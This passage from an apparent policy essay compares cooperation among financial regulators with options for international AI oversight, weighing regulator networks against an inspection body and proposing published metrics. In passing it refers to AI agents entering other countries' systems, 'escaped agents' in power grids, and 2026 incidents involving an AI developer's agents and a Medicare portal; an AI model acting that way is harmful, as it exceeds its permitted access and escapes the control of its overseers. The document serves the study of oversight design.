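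IOSCO's scoring method shows how a review can miss whether cooperation works. A jurisdiction earned full marks for cooperation if it had the legal authority to share information and an agreement for doing so, whether or not it ever used them. The FSB likewise judged progress in adopting rules, not their effectiveness. The United States did not answer the FSB's questions about cross-border cooperation, so the review has little information about the largest financial market.

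### The dispute over regulatory networks

Legal scholars debated what regulators could achieve together before these measurements existed. The best-known optimist is Anne-Marie Slaughter (2004), who thought networks of national officials could create a "genuine global rule of law without centralized global institutions". When regulators meet, they often copy each other's rules, help each other comply with international agreements and cooperate on cases. A network can also survey practice in many countries and publish a code, and Slaughter argued that the breadth of the survey gives the code authority.

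The legal scholar Kal Raustiala expected networks of regulators to add to treaties, not replace them. As regulators adopt similar rules, their governments find it easier to reach a formal agreement. A network also becomes more useful to its existing members each time another regulator joins, so it can grow without anyone forcing countries to take part.

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), Pierre-Hugues Verdier argued that networks of national regulators work well when every country gains from doing the same thing, but badly when countries want different outcomes or when one can gain by agreeing to a rule and quietly ignoring it. A network has no money to compensate countries that lose from a rule and no power to punish those that break it. Its members are also officials who answer to their own governments.

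IOSCO's failure to set common capital requirements for securities firms fits his account. Its members gave up trying in 1992, after the SEC objected that the proposed rules were too weak. Each country's firms stood to gain or lose from the rules, and IOSCO had no way to settle the disagreement.

*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) summarises Verdier's claim as being that networks are "basically ignorable". It defends networks by pointing to their achievements in bank capital, accounting standards and drug regulation. Slaughter has since recalled, in strategy+business, that in 1996 she was optimistic enough to call networks "a kind of panacea". Ahdieh's *Coordination and Conflict* describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" in scholars' enthusiasm for them.

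The later evidence supports parts of both positions. The MMoU increased enforcement even though it isn't legally binding, as Slaughter would have expected. But sharing a trader's account file is an easy case by Verdier's test, because few governments want to protect a foreign fraudster. IOSCO also took votes and committee seats away from members that stayed out, so the MMoU had penalties that a looser network would lack. The banks' shift of risk into third countries is closer to what Verdier feared. Beck and colleagues found that pairs of countries were more likely to cooperate when their banks could push risk onto others, and no network stopped them.

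### Why Europe went further

The EU has moved some financial supervision from national authorities to common ones with supranational power.

| Common supervisor | Whom it supervises directly | Since | What prompted the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) | Credit-rating agencies | 2011 | The agencies' failures before the 2008 crisis |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | More than 100 of the largest banks in the euro area | 2014 | The euro-area debt crisis |
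| Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) | About 40 high-risk financial groups | Planned for 2028 | Danske and other money-laundering scandals |

Unlike a college, these bodies have direct power over firms and do not need a national regulator's agreement to use it. The ECB can order a bank to hold more capital, inspect its offices and withdraw its licence. ESMA fined five Moody's companies a total of €3.7 million in 2021 over conflicts of interest. National supervisors still do much of the daily work, and the ECB's teams for each bank include their staff. The EU has since extended the approach to crypto, where the EBA supervises the issuers of the most significant stablecoins.

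Several conditions made these transfers of authority possible, and money was the most important in the ECB's case. In June 2012 euro-area leaders wanted their common rescue fund to be able to put money directly into failing banks. Germany and other likely contributors would not pay for banks that other countries supervised, so the leaders agreed to create a common supervisor first.

Sharing a currency also makes bank failures harder to contain, because a euro-area government cannot print money to rescue its banks. Beck and colleagues add that members of a currency union share a central bank that lends in emergencies, and each government is tempted to let the others deal with its own banks' problems. A common supervisor reduces that temptation. Britain, Sweden and Denmark, which had their own currencies, stayed out of the common supervision.

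Europe also had the legal framework. The EU treaties already allowed governments to give the ECB supervisory tasks by unanimous vote, so they didn't need to negotiate a new treaty. Banks could challenge the ECB in an existing court, and national authorities were used to obeying EU law. Even with these advantages and a crisis under way, the ECB didn't start supervising banks until more than two years after the leaders' decision.

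ESMA's case was easier for a different reason, which is that few European governments had a large rating agency of their own to protect. There were only a few large agencies, the biggest were American, and their ratings were used in every member state. The same reason may help explain why the AI Act gave the job of enforcing the rules on general-purpose models to the Commission rather than national authorities. Governments probably find it easier to hand over power when the companies are mostly foreign. If that is right, the American and Chinese governments would be the last to give up power over their AI developers.

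It is too early to say how much safer these supervisors have made Europe. The bank-stability data end in 2013, before the ECB began supervising banks, and AMLA has not yet started direct supervision.

### On which side of Verdier's line AI falls

AI supervision consists of several tasks, and they fall on different sides of the line. The table is an inference from Verdier's test.

| Task | Do countries' interests conflict? | Does cheating pay? | Would a network be enough? |
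|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on test methods and report formats | Little | No | Yes, perhaps even with China |
| Warning a country that an agent has entered its systems | Sometimes, because the news embarrasses the developer | Somewhat, since the victim may never notice | Among allies, if someone checks |
| Handing over logs after an incident | Often, because the records may show legal liability | Yes | Only if each side needs the other's help |
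| Sharing details of unreleased models | Strongly | Yes | For a few close allies at most |
| Limiting or pausing the training of more capable models | Strongly | Yes, and the gain could be enormous | No |

A simple model of repeated exchange shows why cheating matters so much. Suppose two countries help each other every month. Helping costs each of them *c*, and receiving help is worth *b*. If one country secretly stops helping, it keeps receiving help for *k* months until the other finds out and stops too. A country that values next month's benefits at a fraction *d* of this month's does better by staying honest only if:

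*d*ᵏ ≥ *c* ÷ *b*

If *d* is 0.9 and the burden of helping is half the benefit of being helped, cooperation survives as long as each side can detect cheating within six months. If the burden is 80 per cent of the benefit, each side has to detect cheating within two months. If the burden is greater than the benefit, a country has no reason to cooperate, however quickly the other side would detect cheating.

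Cooperation is relatively easy for securities regulators because sending a file takes little effort, the favours are fairly equal, and a refusal is obvious at once. An AI agreement between the United States and its allies would be more burdensome and its benefits less equal, but their trade, intelligence and defence ties can make up for some of the difference.

Almost every condition for cooperation is worse between the United States and China. Each government sees leadership in AI as a source of military and economic power, so each has reason not to disclose what its models can do. A secret training run might go undetected for months. Both would benefit from cooperating, since neither wants the other's agents loose in its power grid, but the benefits cover only a narrow range of dangers. A network could handle contact points, common terms and warnings about escaped agents, but a promise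 to hold back a more powerful model would work only if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

#### The case for inspectors

That need for checking is the best argument for an international body with inspection powers. Rivals can accept inspections as a substitute for trust. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear plants in most of the world. In the model above, inspectors shorten *k*, which can make an agreement worth keeping when it otherwise would not be.

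Evidence from finance supports this argument. A home authority may protect its own institutions, as the Bank of England did over BCCI. Cooperation did not measurably help the largest banks, and risk moved to countries outside the agreements. China opened its audit files only when American inspectors could choose what to read. Some supervisory failures would also be harder to repair in AI than in banking, because nobody can recall stolen model weights, whereas a failed bank can be wound up and its savers repaid.

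An inspection body could also serve countries that will never have much to offer in exchange for information. Brazil, for example, would not have to persuade an American authority to help if inspectors had the right to see the logs and a duty to report to every member.

The nuclear comparison has limits because inspectors can measure uranium, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving customers. Even nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, though they regularly visited its declared sites. An AI inspectorate would need technical access to the computers, and the companies and governments with the most to hide would resist giving it.

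#### The case for cooperation alone

The first argument for relying on national authorities is that they can begin now. The MMoU started with a few signatories and measurably affected enforcement without a treaty. An inspection body would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments, and waiting for both could leave other countries with nothing.

Europe's experience also suggests that a common authority for AI is unlikely soon. The EU had a court, a central bank, shared laws and a crisis that threatened its currency, yet its member states still gave a common authority power over only a limited set of firms. The world has no equivalent of any of these for AI. A weak treaty body might even do harm if governments took its approval as proof that a model was safe.

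Differences between countries also weaken the case for a stronger authority. Beck and colleagues found that countries cooperate less, and in looser forms, when their laws and preferences differ, and they argue that this can be the right decision. Common rules fit nobody well when members want different things. Governments that disagree about political speech, military use and the value of rapid progress would have trouble agreeing on instructions for a single inspectorate. The inspectorate would also hold secrets about every leading model in one place, making it an attractive target for spies.

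Starting with cooperation doesn't rule out adding inspectors later. If Raustiala is right, authorities that have agreed on logs, test methods and definitions will find a treaty easier to write. The arguments for cooperation and for a stronger authority also apply partly to different tasks. The case for cooperation is convincing for incidents, testing and evidence among countries that broadly trust each other. It is much weaker for an agreement between rivals to restrain their most capable models, and nothing in the record of financial supervision suggests that a memorandum could sustain such an agreement.

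### What an AI arrangement should publish

Better figures would help settle these arguments. The measures below are an inference from the gaps in the financial evidence.

| Measure | How to count it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Days from request to complete reply: the median and the slowest tenth | Slow replies that take longer than developers must keep their logs |
| Outcome of requests | Number answered in full, in part, refused or withdrawn, with the grounds for refusal | One authority often citing national interest |
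| Who gave the first warning | For each serious incident, whether the affected country's authority first heard from the developer, another authority, the victim or the press | Authorities often learning from the press |
| Delay in warning | Days from the developer's first internal record to the notice | Delays longer than the agreed limit |
| Routine exchanges | Exchanges that did not follow a suspected breach | Almost none, as with crypto |
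| Coverage | Share of frontier developers, and of the computing power they use, within reach of a member that can compel records and share them | Testing or training moving to countries outside |
| Staged incidents | Share of practice requests that produced complete records on time | Good laws but poor results |

The slowest response times should be reported separately because a median can hide them. If an authority answers nine requests in 10 days each and one in 200 days, its median is still 10 days, even though the delayed request may well have been the most important.

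Who gave the first warning may be the most revealing measure, because it doesn't depend on anyone having made a request. Of the three OpenAI incidents in 2026 involving the Medicare portal, Hugging Face and the German website, only the Medicare breach is a clear case of a government hearing from the developer before the public did.

Authorities could improve some of these numbers without cooperating more. An official who privately discourages a counterpart from asking has no refusal to record, which is why the table includes withdrawn requests. A low number of refusals can also mean that authorities rarely ask, as with crypto. Someone other than the authorities should therefore check the records, and the arrangement should publish totals once a year so that they do not reveal a current investigation.

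It should also publish the date on which each pair of authorities became able to share compelled information. Silvers could study the MMoU only because IOSCO's members joined on known dates. But his data included thousands of linked pairs of countries, whereas an AI agreement would start with far fewer, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Statistics will be of little use with so small a group for many years, so most of the evidence will have to come from staged incidents and detailed reviews of real ones.
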